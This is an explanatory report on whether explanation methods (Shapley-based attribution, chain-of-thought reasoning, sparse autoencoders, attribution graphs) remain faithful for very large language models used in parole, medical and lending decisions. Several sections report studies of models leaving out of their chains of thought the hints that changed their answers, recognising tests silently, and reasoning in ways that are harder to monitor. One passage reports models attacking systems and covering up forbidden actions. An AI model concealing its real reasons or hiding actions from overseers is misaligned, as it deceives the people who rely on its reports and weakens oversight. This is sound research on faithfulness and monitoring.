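A parole file or a patient's notes can be thousands of words long, and a language model may respond with several paragraphs. LIME and SHAP explain an output by repeatedly changing the input and rerunning the model. People often say that such methods fail on models with hundreds of billions of parameters. The most obvious reason would be the amount of computation they need, which is also the easiest reason to check.

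### How many runs an explanation needs

If a file is divided into 100 parts, such as sentences, the formula for exact Shapley values requires the model's output for every combination of parts. That means $2^{100}$ runs, or about $1.3\times10^{30}$. At a billion runs per second, they would take 40 trillion years, so exact values are impractical to compute for small models too.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, get by with far fewer runs because a language model's output often depends on only a few combinations of parts. Their example is a film review with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Suppose a model rates how positive the sentence is from 0 to 100, and hiding words gives these made-up scores:

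| Words left in | Score |
|---|---|
| "never" and "fails" | 90 |
| "never" only | 20 |
| "fails" only | 10 |
| neither | 70 |

The Shapley values are +15 for "never" and +5 for "fails". A reader would think both words are positive, although either one alone makes the sentence negative. More computation would not correct this, because the values are already exact. Kang and colleagues report that methods that score words separately do assign positive sentiment to both words.

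SPEX writes the output as a sum with one term for every combination $T$ of parts. If $S$ is the set of hidden parts,

$$f(S)=\sum_{T}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T)$$

Each $F(T)$ is a fixed number, added when an even number of the parts in $T$ are hidden and subtracted when an odd number are. In the example, the constant term is 47.5, "never" gets 7.5, "fails" gets 2.5 and the pair gets 32.5. These add up to 90. The pair has by far the largest term apart from the constant, so the explanation treats "never fails" as a unit.

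An input with 100 parts has $2^{100}$ terms, but SPEX assumes that nearly all of them are close to zero. It hides parts of the input in patterns that add many terms together, so that usually only one term in each sum is large. When SPEX then changes the patterns slightly, the large term either changes sign or stays the same, depending on which parts it involves. The sequence of signs therefore identifies those parts, much as an error-correcting code recovers a message from a noisy line. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that this takes about 20,000 model runs for 100 parts and combinations of up to five.

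Butler and colleagues reduced the number of runs to about a tenth, or 2,000. They noticed that when a large combination matters, the smaller ones inside it usually matter too. If three words matter together, for instance, the pairs among them probably do too. Their program, ProxySPEX, hides parts of the input at random, records the model's outputs and trains hundreds or thousands of decision trees to predict those outputs from which parts were hidden. It then calculates the important combinations from the trees. In two tasks, about 200 terms were enough to match the faithfulness of the full set.

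Both programs depend on these assumptions. SPEX can fail if too many combinations matter, and ProxySPEX did worse in simulations where large combinations mattered but the smaller ones did not. Even when the programs work, 200 terms are too many for most people to read.

### What the runs cost

A language model does roughly two operations per parameter for each token it reads. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so one with 400 billion parameters would need about $1.6\times10^{15}$ operations to read a 2,000-token file. The table assumes a chip that sustains $4\times10^{14}$ operations per second.

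| | Runs | Operations | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the file once | 1 | $1.6\times10^{15}$ | 4 seconds |
| ProxySPEX | 2,000 | $3.2\times10^{18}$ | about 2 hours |
| SPEX | 20,000 | $3.2\times10^{19}$ | about 22 hours |

A model this large would be spread over several chips, but the total work would be the same. A parole board could set aside two hours of one chip's time for a disputed decision. A hospital explaining each of 1,000 reports a day would need about 93 chips running continuously.

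A higher parameter count can increase the computation needed for each run, but it does not change the number of runs. The computation per run depends on how many parameters the model uses for each token rather than on its total. A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters but uses 33 billion per token, so ProxySPEX would take about 11 minutes on the same file. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would take about 35 minutes.

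Longer inputs need more runs. Butler and colleagues increase the runs in proportion to $n\log n$ for $n$ parts, so 1,000 parts need about 15 times as many runs as 100. If the file is also ten times longer, each run takes ten times as long, and the two hours become about two weeks. The user could keep to 100 parts by making each one ten times longer, but the explanation would be less precise.

A faster method, leave-one-out, removes each part once and records how the output changes. For 100 parts, this would take the 400-billion-parameter model about seven minutes. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation further by reusing earlier calculations, testing groups of text before the parts within them, and using a smaller model in place of the large one. The last shortcut is risky because the two models may rely on different parts of the file.

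Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, proved that the number of runs for leave-one-out need not keep growing with the length of the text. Their method gradually fades parts of the input instead of deleting them. It assumes that the model is stable, which roughly means that complicated effects of fading many parts together are small. The number of runs then depends on the error $\varepsilon$ that the user accepts:

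$$\text{runs}\;\propto\;\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}$$

Halving the error requires slightly more than twice as many runs. The researchers also proved that no algorithm with the same kind of access can do better in general. Each run takes more computation than an ordinary one because it has to compute derivatives inside the model. They tested the method on a model with only 1 billion parameters.

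Leave-one-out scores can also miss information that appears more than once. If a prisoner's file mentions the same parole violation on two pages, removing just one of them may not change the decision, so both pages get a score of zero even if the violation decided the case.

Gradient-based methods need very few runs of the model. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, timed several methods on film reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Their own gradient method took 0.32 seconds per review, integrated gradients took 6.45 seconds, and a method that blanks out one token at a time took 45.2 seconds. If time grows in proportion to parameter count, the same three methods would take about 16 seconds, five minutes and 38 minutes per review, respectively, on a model with 400 billion parameters.

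Explaining every sentence of a long answer takes even more computation. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) checked its scores by removing earlier text and measuring the effect on each part of the output. The number of runs grows with the square of the output's length, so the researchers stopped at 100 parts.

### Words are not reasons

Suppose the word "alcohol" gets the highest score in a prisoner's file. The score doesn't show whether the model treated it as a sign of relapse or as part of a sentence about completed treatment. Scoring whole sentences gives a shorter list, but a sentence can also count for or against him in more than one way. Rudin makes the same objection to saliency maps, which show which parts of an image a model uses but not how it uses them.

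Much of the total score also goes to text that the user did not write. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) applied integrated gradients to a language model's answers to 120 factual questions. On average, only 25% of the total score went to the question, while 29% went to the model's own earlier words, 10% to general instructions and 36% to formatting tokens. Much of the formatting share went to a token that marks the start of the text and carries no content.

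Input-based explanations correctly assign part of the score to words the model has already written, because those words are part of the input when it predicts the next one. In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help it predict "noir", but the meaning comes from "black". The difference between helping a prediction and supplying its meaning matters if, for instance, a summary of a prisoner's file includes a conviction he never had. The words before the conviction in the summary may get the highest scores, and a developer could wrongly conclude that nothing in the file led to the error.

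Nguyen held the model's earlier words fixed and repeated the calculation, so that only the prompt could receive a score. On average, almost half of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens changed. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) instead traces influence back through the generated text to the prompt. In tests on two models with 8 billion parameters each, this improved faithfulness by 11% on average and up to 30%.

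### Reducing an answer to one number

Shapley values divide a number, so someone has to choose a number to represent a written answer. Kang and colleagues keep the original answer and measure the probability the model assigns to it when parts of the prompt are hidden. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) have the model write a new answer each time and measure its similarity to the original.

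Averaging the change in log-probability over a whole output can hide an important detail, and so can measuring how similar a new output is to the old one. Suppose a 400-token summary says that a patient is not allergic to penicillin. If hiding one sentence of the notes lowers the log-probability of "not" by 4, a large drop, the average over the summary falls by only 0.01. A new summary without "not" may otherwise be very similar to the old one. The doctor could ask for an explanation of that one word, but would have to know in advance that it was important.

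Even a single word in a model's answer can be described by several numbers. Nguyen ranked the prompt tokens using three of them: the word's raw score inside the model, its probability and the logarithm of its probability. The correlations between the three rankings were only 0.47 to 0.62.

Language models also usually choose words partly at random, which can break one of the guarantees of Shapley values. The scores should add up to the difference between the output for the full prompt and the output for an empty one, because the output for each combination in between is added once and subtracted once, and so cancels out. If the program runs the model separately each time, the two outputs may differ and no longer cancel. With two features, each of these outputs has a weight of one half, so one that scores 50 the first time and 40 the second leaves an error of 5 points in the total.

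Naudot and colleagues restore the guarantee by saving the first answer for each combination and reusing it, which also requires fewer runs. But the scores then depend on one set of random answers, so another user who starts again may get different scores.

They also analyse a version that needs fewer runs because it varies only a few neighbouring parts at a time and keeps the rest of the prompt in place. With 100 parts and groups of five, it needs at most 3,072 runs. But it loses two of the guarantees. In their four-part example, two parts that contributed equally got scores of 0.5 and 0.25, and the scores added up to 1.25 instead of 2.

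Surrogate trees have a more serious problem with open-ended answers. The heart-disease tree described earlier only had to imitate a yes/no answer based on 13 facts. A.X K2 has a vocabulary of 163,840 tokens, so there are about $10^{52}$ possible inputs of ten tokens, and its answers can be of any length. A tree with eight leaves can give at most eight answers. ProxySPEX avoids this problem by training its trees to predict one number for each version of a single file, but those trees don't explain how the model would treat another file.

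### Text with holes in it

Most of these methods measure a word's effect by removing it or replacing it with a placeholder. ProxySPEX hides about half of the input's parts in a typical run. A model that has rarely seen text like this may respond strangely, and the explanation will partly describe that response. Slack and colleagues used the same weakness to hide a model's racism from LIME and SHAP, but with language models it can mislead people even when nobody intends it.

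*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for faithful scores. They must predict what happens when someone changes the input, and the model must have been trained on inputs changed in that way. Methods that remove words usually fail the second condition. Gradients fail the first because they measure the effect of a tiny change in a token's numerical representation, while people want to know the effect of removing the whole word.

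Tests of faithfulness have the same problem because they also remove words. *ICE* (2026) found in several languages that the results depended on how the words were removed. Some prompts made explanations worse than chance, and a model's confidence did not predict how faithful its explanation was.

One method that Huang and Chan tested uses a second language model to fill the gaps with plausible words. It still did worse than every other method except random scores at finding words that were enough to preserve the output. But it was slow, so they ran it with reduced settings, and it might have done better with more computing time.

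### Closed models and changing routes

Outsiders cannot compute gradients for a model whose owner keeps its parameters secret. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) notes that commercial services may give only the log-probabilities of tokens. Those are enough for SPEX, which Kang and colleagues used on GPT-4o mini, a closed OpenAI model.

The SPEX paper tests a large language model on a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two uses of "trolley". SPEX found that these words, together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards the wrong answer, which suggests that it was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. A developer could test this by rewording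 the question.

If a service returns only text, the user has to estimate probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly. Estimating a probability near 50% with a typical error of five percentage points takes about 100 answers. At that rate, ProxySPEX would need 200,000 runs instead of 2,000.

Even with access to the parameters, integrated gradients can miss jumps in the output of models such as A.X K2 and Kimi K3. These models use only some of their parts (called experts) for each token, so a small change in the input can switch a token to different experts and make the output jump. Nguyen measured this on a model with 7 billion parameters. The method's scores should have added up to the change in output, but with 200 steps the typical gap was 47% of that change. Holding the choice of experts fixed reduced the gap to 17%.

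The scores were still useful for ranking words by importance. For 91% of the tokens tested, removing the highest-ranked words affected the output more than removing words in random order. But a score of 20% does not mean that a word contributed a fifth of the answer.

### Whether faithfulness falls with size

Kang and colleagues measure an explanation's faithfulness by hiding random parts of a prompt and checking how well it predicts the model's output. They report the result as R². SPEX did about 20% better than methods that score each part separately. ProxySPEX beat a linear fit similar to LIME's by about 15% to 25%.

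SHAP's R² was below zero on the same kind of test, so its predictions were worse than always guessing the average output. This is partly because Shapley values are meant to divide up one score, not to predict outputs when half the text is missing. But people who use SHAP's scores to predict how the model would respond to other versions of the file would be badly misled.

These results come from fairly small models. Kang and colleagues used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters for their question-answering tests. Butler and colleagues name models with 8 billion parameters in their main text and one with 3 billion in the appendix. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) tested its method on seven prompts and eight models, including several with 1.1 billion to 1.7 billion parameters. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists six methods that score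 parts of the input. Researchers had tried them on models such as BERT, GPT-2, T5 and LLaMA-2, which are all small or old by current standards.

Huang and Chan tested seven methods on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, compressed to fit on one chip. One test kept mostly the high-scoring words and measured how well this preserved the output. The methods scored between 0.59 and 0.62 on average, compared with 0.51 for randomly assigned word scores. The other test removed mostly the high-scoring words and measured how much the output changed. The methods scored between 0.37 and 0.42, compared with 0.38 for random scores, and three of the seven did worse than random.

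The same seven methods had similar trouble on the smaller models. On the removal test, two of them did no better than random scores on one model, and three did no better on the other. Most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the text remained. Huang and Chan could not tell whether this was because the models needed more context or because the methods had misranked the most important words.

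*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) describes earlier research that compared a model with 355 million parameters with one with 13 billion. That research found no clear effect of size on faithfulness, and the results depended mostly on the dataset and the explanation method.

So there is little evidence that explanations become less faithful as models grow, at least up to 70 billion parameters, though they are often weak in much smaller models too. None of these experiments reached the hundreds of billions of parameters in the original claim, and a model that large may combine distant parts of a file in ways that smaller ones can't. For now, it is safer to call these methods unproven at that size than to say they have failed there.

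### A language model used as a risk score

Most of these problems disappear when a language model gets a fixed list of facts and must return one number. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) used four models with 3 billion to 9 billion parameters to predict bankruptcies, loan repayments and the expiry of financial licences. Each prompt listed 15 to 21 named facts, and the model replied with a probability.

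Here SHAP has a number to divide and a meaningful name for each feature. Instead of leaving holes in the text, it can replace a company's figures with typical figures from the data, although the combinations may still be unrealistic. With 21 features, four random orders and five typical cases for comparison, it needed about 440 runs per case:

$$4\times(21+1)\times5=440$$

KernelSHAP would have needed about 2,205 runs. On the chip assumed above, 440 runs of a dense 400-billion-parameter model with a 300-token prompt would take about four and a half minutes. A bank could therefore explain every refusal, even with a very large model.

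Feature scores can also be used when the input is free text, if the output is fixed. *Shapley in Context* (2026) uses Shapley values to explain a language model that reads financial text and returns a measure of risk. It shows that the scores follow certain principles financial analysts would expect, but lists the amount of computing required as a limitation. A hospital could do something similar with a model that reads a patient's notes and returns the probability of sepsis. The doctor would still have to work out how the model interpreted a highly ranked phrase. The theorems about feature scores also still apply, so the scores could not guarantee how the prediction would change if one of the facts in the notes changed.

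In the financial tests, the models predicted poorly. Their average AUC ranged from 0.53 to 0.64, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, and two of the four did worse than guessing on the licence data. AlMarri and colleagues also compared the models' SHAP values with those of LightGBM, a conventional program that builds many decision trees. On average, the SHAP values agreed on whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction for only 55% to 60% of features. As in the earlier comparisons between models, this disagreement doesn't show that SHAP was wrong.

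A larger language model would probably predict better, but for a short list of facts, a parole board or bank could use an additive model, which needs no separate explanation and is often nearly as accurate as a black box. A language model is more useful for reading the whole file and writing about it, and SHAP works least well on those tasks.

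## Whether a large model's own account or its internals can serve as the explanation

A parole board can ask a language model for its reasons and get an answer in plain English. Researchers can instead study the numbers the model computes while producing its answer. Neither approach requires hiding parts of the case file, so both avoid the unnatural inputs that make many other explanations of language models hard to trust.

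### Why written reasons appeal to doctors and officials

Doctors and judges already explain their decisions in sentences, and a sentence can include a claim that others can check. If a model writes that a prisoner missed two appointments with his probation officer, the parole board can look in the file. In the radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, doctors who saw a model's step-by-step reasoning were more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. Written reasons also take no more computing than any other paragraph of the same length.

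A chain of thought is more likely to be faithful than reasons the model writes after its answer, because only steps written before the answer can affect it. On a hard problem, the model may need those steps to reach the right answer.

A chain of thought doesn't always affect the answer, either. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or added mistakes to them, then checked whether the answer changed. The effect varied a lot between tasks. Other researchers measured models' internal activity and found that the answer was often fixed early, and that the models kept writing reasoning that made little difference to it.

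### The hint test

To test whether a chain of thought is faithful, researchers plant an influence that they know about:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. They ask again, but add a hint that points to another answer, such as a note that a professor favours C.
3. If the model now answers C, the hint probably caused the change.
4. They check whether the chain of thought mentions the professor. If it argues for C purely on the merits, it has left out something that decided the answer.

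Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint, including an answer the model had supposedly given earlier and information obtained without permission. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a doctor can't assume that a long, detailed explanation is complete. Even when training led models to use hints more often, they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

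Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, including several with more than 100 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each kind of hint, for a total of 3,486 runs per model. When a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. The DeepSeek model has 685 billion parameters, so a very large model can do well on this test. A model's family and training predicted its result better than its size did.

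How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. When the hint was an answer they had supposedly given earlier, they acknowledged it only 35.5% of the time. The equivalent in a parole case would be a model that repeats its previous assessment of a prisoner and presents it as new.

All these percentages are rough. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases with three automatic methods, the measured rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

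### What the reader of the answer sees

A patient or prisoner may get the model's answer without its chain of thought. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young studied 10,506 cases where a hint pointed to a wrong answer and a model chose it. Young searched the chain of thought and the answer text for words connected with the hint. These words appeared only in the chain of thought in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer text in 0.5%.

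The table gives the share of cases in which hint words appeared only in the chain of thought, for six of the models.

| Model | Parameters | Only in the chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 685 billion | 92.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 23.7% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 196 billion | 94.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 117 billion | 93.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 19.6% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 7 billion | 58.9% |

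DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the most faithful chains of thought in the other study, but its answers rarely mentioned the hint. If a bank kept the chain of thought and sent its customer only the answer, the bank could have the real reason on record while the customer read a different one.

Searching for words is crude. Young's list includes "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which could easily turn up by chance in a chain of thought thousands of tokens long. Some models may also have picked the wrong answer without any influence from the hint. But words such as "stolen" and "unauthorized" are unlikely to appear by chance in an exam question, and in 62.7% of cases with hints about improperly obtained information, the words still appeared only in the chain of thought.

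### Ordinary questions

Most medical and parole files contain no planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) looked for unfaithful reasoning about ordinary questions by asking each one in both directions, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether B came out later than A. If one film did come out later, a consistent model must answer yes to one question and no to the other.

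Researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly said no in 198 of 200 runs. In the example they give, it reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly said no in 126 of 200 runs. This time it argued that the comparison made no sense for places on different continents.

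A pair counted as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its mistakes matched the model's general leaning towards yes or no on that type of question. Of 4,834 pairs, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49%, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on 0.04%, which is two pairs.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did badly on Anthropic's hint test and almost perfectly on the test by Arcuschin and colleagues. The results are compatible because Anthropic counted omissions only among answers that a hint had changed, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted failures among all pairs. Their test also detects a hidden influence only when the model contradicts itself. If a model marked down every prisoner from one district and always gave some other reason, its answers would be consistent and it would pass.

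Arcuschin and colleagues can't be certain that the models leaned towards an answer before finding arguments for it, because changing the wording may have led a model to recall different facts. However, they found signs of this leaning in the models' internal activity before the reasoning began.

### Stated reasons and feature scores

AlMarri and colleagues also compared what four small language models said about their financial predictions with SHAP values, which score each feature's influence. They asked the models whether each feature would have a positive, negative or neutral effect, so guessing would have been right a third of the time. The models' average agreement with their SHAP values ranged from 25% to 50%, or from 29% to 57% when they also had to write a short explanation. Two models said that the feature with the most influence on their bankruptcy predictions had a positive effect,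 but its SHAP values showed a strongly negative one.

AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models judged features by their names, such as "profit" or "liabilities". But the question was about the task in general, not about a particular company or the model's own prediction. A model could answer sensibly about bankruptcy and still use the figures differently when predicting it. The study is therefore weaker evidence about the reasons a model gives for a single decision.

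Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, studied more than 85,000 individual decisions. Two Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions and then explained their answers. The researchers scored each word of the question for its influence on the answer and for its influence on the explanation, then compared the two rankings. The average rank correlation was between 0.11 and 0.22 with LIME, depending on the model and dataset, and between 0.39 and 0.46 with a form of integrated gradients. Explanations of correct answers were no more consistent by this measure than explanations of wrong ones.

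Extra training made the explanations more consistent, even on new subjects. But improvements measured with LIME didn't carry over to integrated gradients, or vice versa. Given the doubts about feature scores, a low correlation may reflect a fault in the scores rather than in the explanation.

### Incomplete reasoning can still be informative

Chains of thought don't need to be complete to help a reader catch misbehaviour. If a model writes that it is using a stolen answer key, the reader has found a problem even if the text leaves other things out. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that unfaithful chains of thought can still be highly informative for this purpose. Young also cites METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, for a similar view.

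A model's chains of thought help a regulator more than they help a prisoner. Suppose that race decided 100 of a model's 1,000 parole recommendations, and that the chains of thought mention race in 40 of those cases. A regulator who reads all 1,000 will find more than enough to start an investigation. The other 60 prisoners will get reasons that leave race out, and they can't tell that anything is missing.

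Chains of thought may also be getting less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A model that can solve a problem without writing down its steps may write steps it didn't use.

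Doctors and patients can already use a model's written reasons as a list of claims to check against the scan or the medical record. A judge shouldn't accept them as proof of the procedure the model "actually applied", the standard the CJEU set for automated decisions. A regulator can run the hint test on any model it can query. It could, for example, add a line to old parole files saying that an earlier panel had refused release, then count how often the recommendation changed and how often the reasons mentioned the line.

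### Finding features in the activations

As a language model processes a file, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The output depends on these activations, so they also reflect any influences that the written reasons leave out. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what activations represent and how the model uses them. Its supporters hope to find those unstated influences and confirm them by changing the activations.

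A neuron is a unit that produces one activation, but many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. One in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by representing each concept as a combination of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover these concepts, called features. It approximates the activations $x$ for one token as

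$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is the combination of neurons that represents feature $i$, and $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is active. In a common version, training makes the approximation as close as possible while penalising the sum of the $f_i$, so that only a few features are active at once.

Suppose a model has two neurons and three features: alcohol (1, 0), treatment (0, 1) and violence (0.6, 0.8). For one token, the neurons' activations are 3 and 4. This could mean alcohol at strength 3 plus treatment at strength 4, for a total of 7, or violence alone at strength 5. Both fit exactly, but violence alone has the lower penalty. Someone who looked at each neuron separately would conclude that the passage was about alcohol treatment.

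A researcher or another language model has to label each of the autoencoder's features by reading the passages that activate it most, and the label can be wrong.

The approximation also loses information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when a sparse autoencoder's version replaces the real activations at one point in a language model, the model usually becomes as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Autoencoders may have improved since then, but a prisoner would still need to know that the lost information didn't decide his case.

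Reading the features takes a lot of work too. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, and many features concern grammar or particular words. If 50 features are active for each token, a 400-token summary produces 20,000 activations at a single layer.

To shorten the list, Anthropic tried averaging the activations over a whole turn of a conversation before looking for features. In one conversation, the assistant said that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it was 95, when the correct answer is 88. The ordinary features were mostly about digits and arithmetic, while the averaged features identified a wrong answer to a number puzzle. But averaging loses detail. A language model that had to pick the right turn out of ten succeeded 95% of the time with the ordinary features and 74% with the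 averaged ones.

### Tracing one answer with an attribution graph

A list of active features doesn't show how they led to the answer. An attribution graph is meant to show this for one prompt. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) applies the idea to GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The method starts by training transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders. Each transcoder takes the input to one part of the model and learns to reproduce that part's output using a few features. Together, the transcoders form a simplified replacement for the model.

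The researcher then runs one prompt through the replacement, calculates how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, and graphs the strongest links. In a made-up example, "missed curfew" adds 3 to a feature for breaking parole terms, "drinking" adds 2, and activity that the transcoders failed to reproduce adds another 5. The graph shows two sensible causes, but they account for only half of the total.

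Anthropic's researchers published attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. They said the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Understanding one graph took hours, they said, even for a prompt of only tens of words, and a parole file can be a hundred times longer.

Researchers can test an explanation of this kind by changing the activations. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Goel and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. The researchers identified features for detecting harm and for refusal that together drew the model's attention away from the correct option. Suppressing one refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

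This is much better evidence than a plausible label, because the explanation correctly predicted the effect of a change. But the case is very simple, with only one letter to explain. A discharge summary has hundreds of words, and any of them might matter to the patient.

Anthropic has studied features even in its large commercial models. It used sparse autoencoders on Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model whose parameter count it hasn't published. Getting from thousands of features to a complete account of one decision is harder.

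### Turning activations into sentences

A newer method would spare people from reading lists of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the higher the reward.

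Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In some cases, the descriptions indicated that the model had recognised that it was being tested, although its text didn't mention this. The researchers checked such findings with other methods.

They needed to, because the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions. A description must contain information about the activation to help rebuild it, but it could also contain false details that don't harm the reconstruction. These descriptions are at least as easy to read as a chain of thought, so a false detail could mislead a judge just as easily.

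Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use another method to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given moment. They conclude that these concepts make up a small, privileged part of the model's activity, and that much more automatic processing happens outside it. If this is right, a model that tried to report its reasons fully would still miss much of what happened.

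### Whether the neurons were readable all along

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, questions the reason for using sparse autoencoders at all. It argues that researchers misread the early evidence and that most neurons have an understandable function. A neuron may extend its function in stages. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which looks unrelated to "iy" if you haven't seen the middle step.

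In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata reports similar results to those for Qwen3-32B in models with trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

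This would be a big improvement. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in the work during talks about buying or working with Goodfire. But Cammarata calls the idea a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that outsiders don't know whether the techniques work on companies' closed models, though at least some probably do.

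Explaining why a model recommended refusing parole also requires more than knowing what each neuron responds to. Someone has to work out how a great many neurons acted together on one file. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) describe the field's ambitious hope of reading a network as people read a computer program. They were still working towards it on a model with a single layer. One obstacle is that strong connections between features can be useless or even harm the model's performance, and a person reading the connections as code would mistake these for part of the program.

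### Where the leading teams stand

Interest in using these methods for high-stakes decisions has spread beyond AI companies. *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026) is an interview with two analysts at the bank Barclays about their method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) includes monitoring and auditing among the field's aims.

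The two best-known teams, however, have moved away from trying to understand whole models. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic on 3 December 2026. Anthropic's team had mainly aimed to break models down into interpretable parts and explain how the parts work together. It now prioritises work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding its causes.

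Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change and doesn't say that full understanding is impossible. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch such behavior. Investigators often need to know which facts in the context led a model to act as it did. A prisoner would want to know much the same thing about a parole recommendation. Anthropic can assign a team of specialists to one serious incident, but no parole system could do that for every case.

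A patient or prisoner can't use these methods today, because the methods require access to the model's activations and someone who can interpret them. Even then, they may not produce a satisfying answer. A judge could hear an expert describe an experiment like the one on Claude 3.5 Haiku, but would need to know how much of the model's behaviour the explanation left out. Regulators are in a better position, since they could ask a developer to investigate a suspected fault and show that changing a feature removes it. But if the model is closed, mostly the developer's employees will be able to do that work, so the regulator would also need access for independent researchers to repeat the test.

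## Whether explanations let a person challenge a decision

A prisoner who receives an accurate explanation of a parole decision still has to persuade someone to reverse it. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that the usual explanation methods don't provide what would justify a reversal.

### Two ways a refusal can be wrong

Suppose a parole board refuses anyone whose estimated chance of rearrest is above 40%. A model estimates one man's chance at 45%, so the board refuses him. If police would rearrest only 30 of every 100 prisoners with the same recorded facts, the model's estimate is too high, and under the board's rule he should have been released. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a decision epistemically incorrect.

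If police would rearrest 50 of every 100 people with this man's record, the record warrants refusing him parole. But he may be one of the 50 they would not rearrest. Refusing him would then be a mistake, although the decision follows from his record, and Freiesleben and colleagues call such a refusal normatively incorrect.

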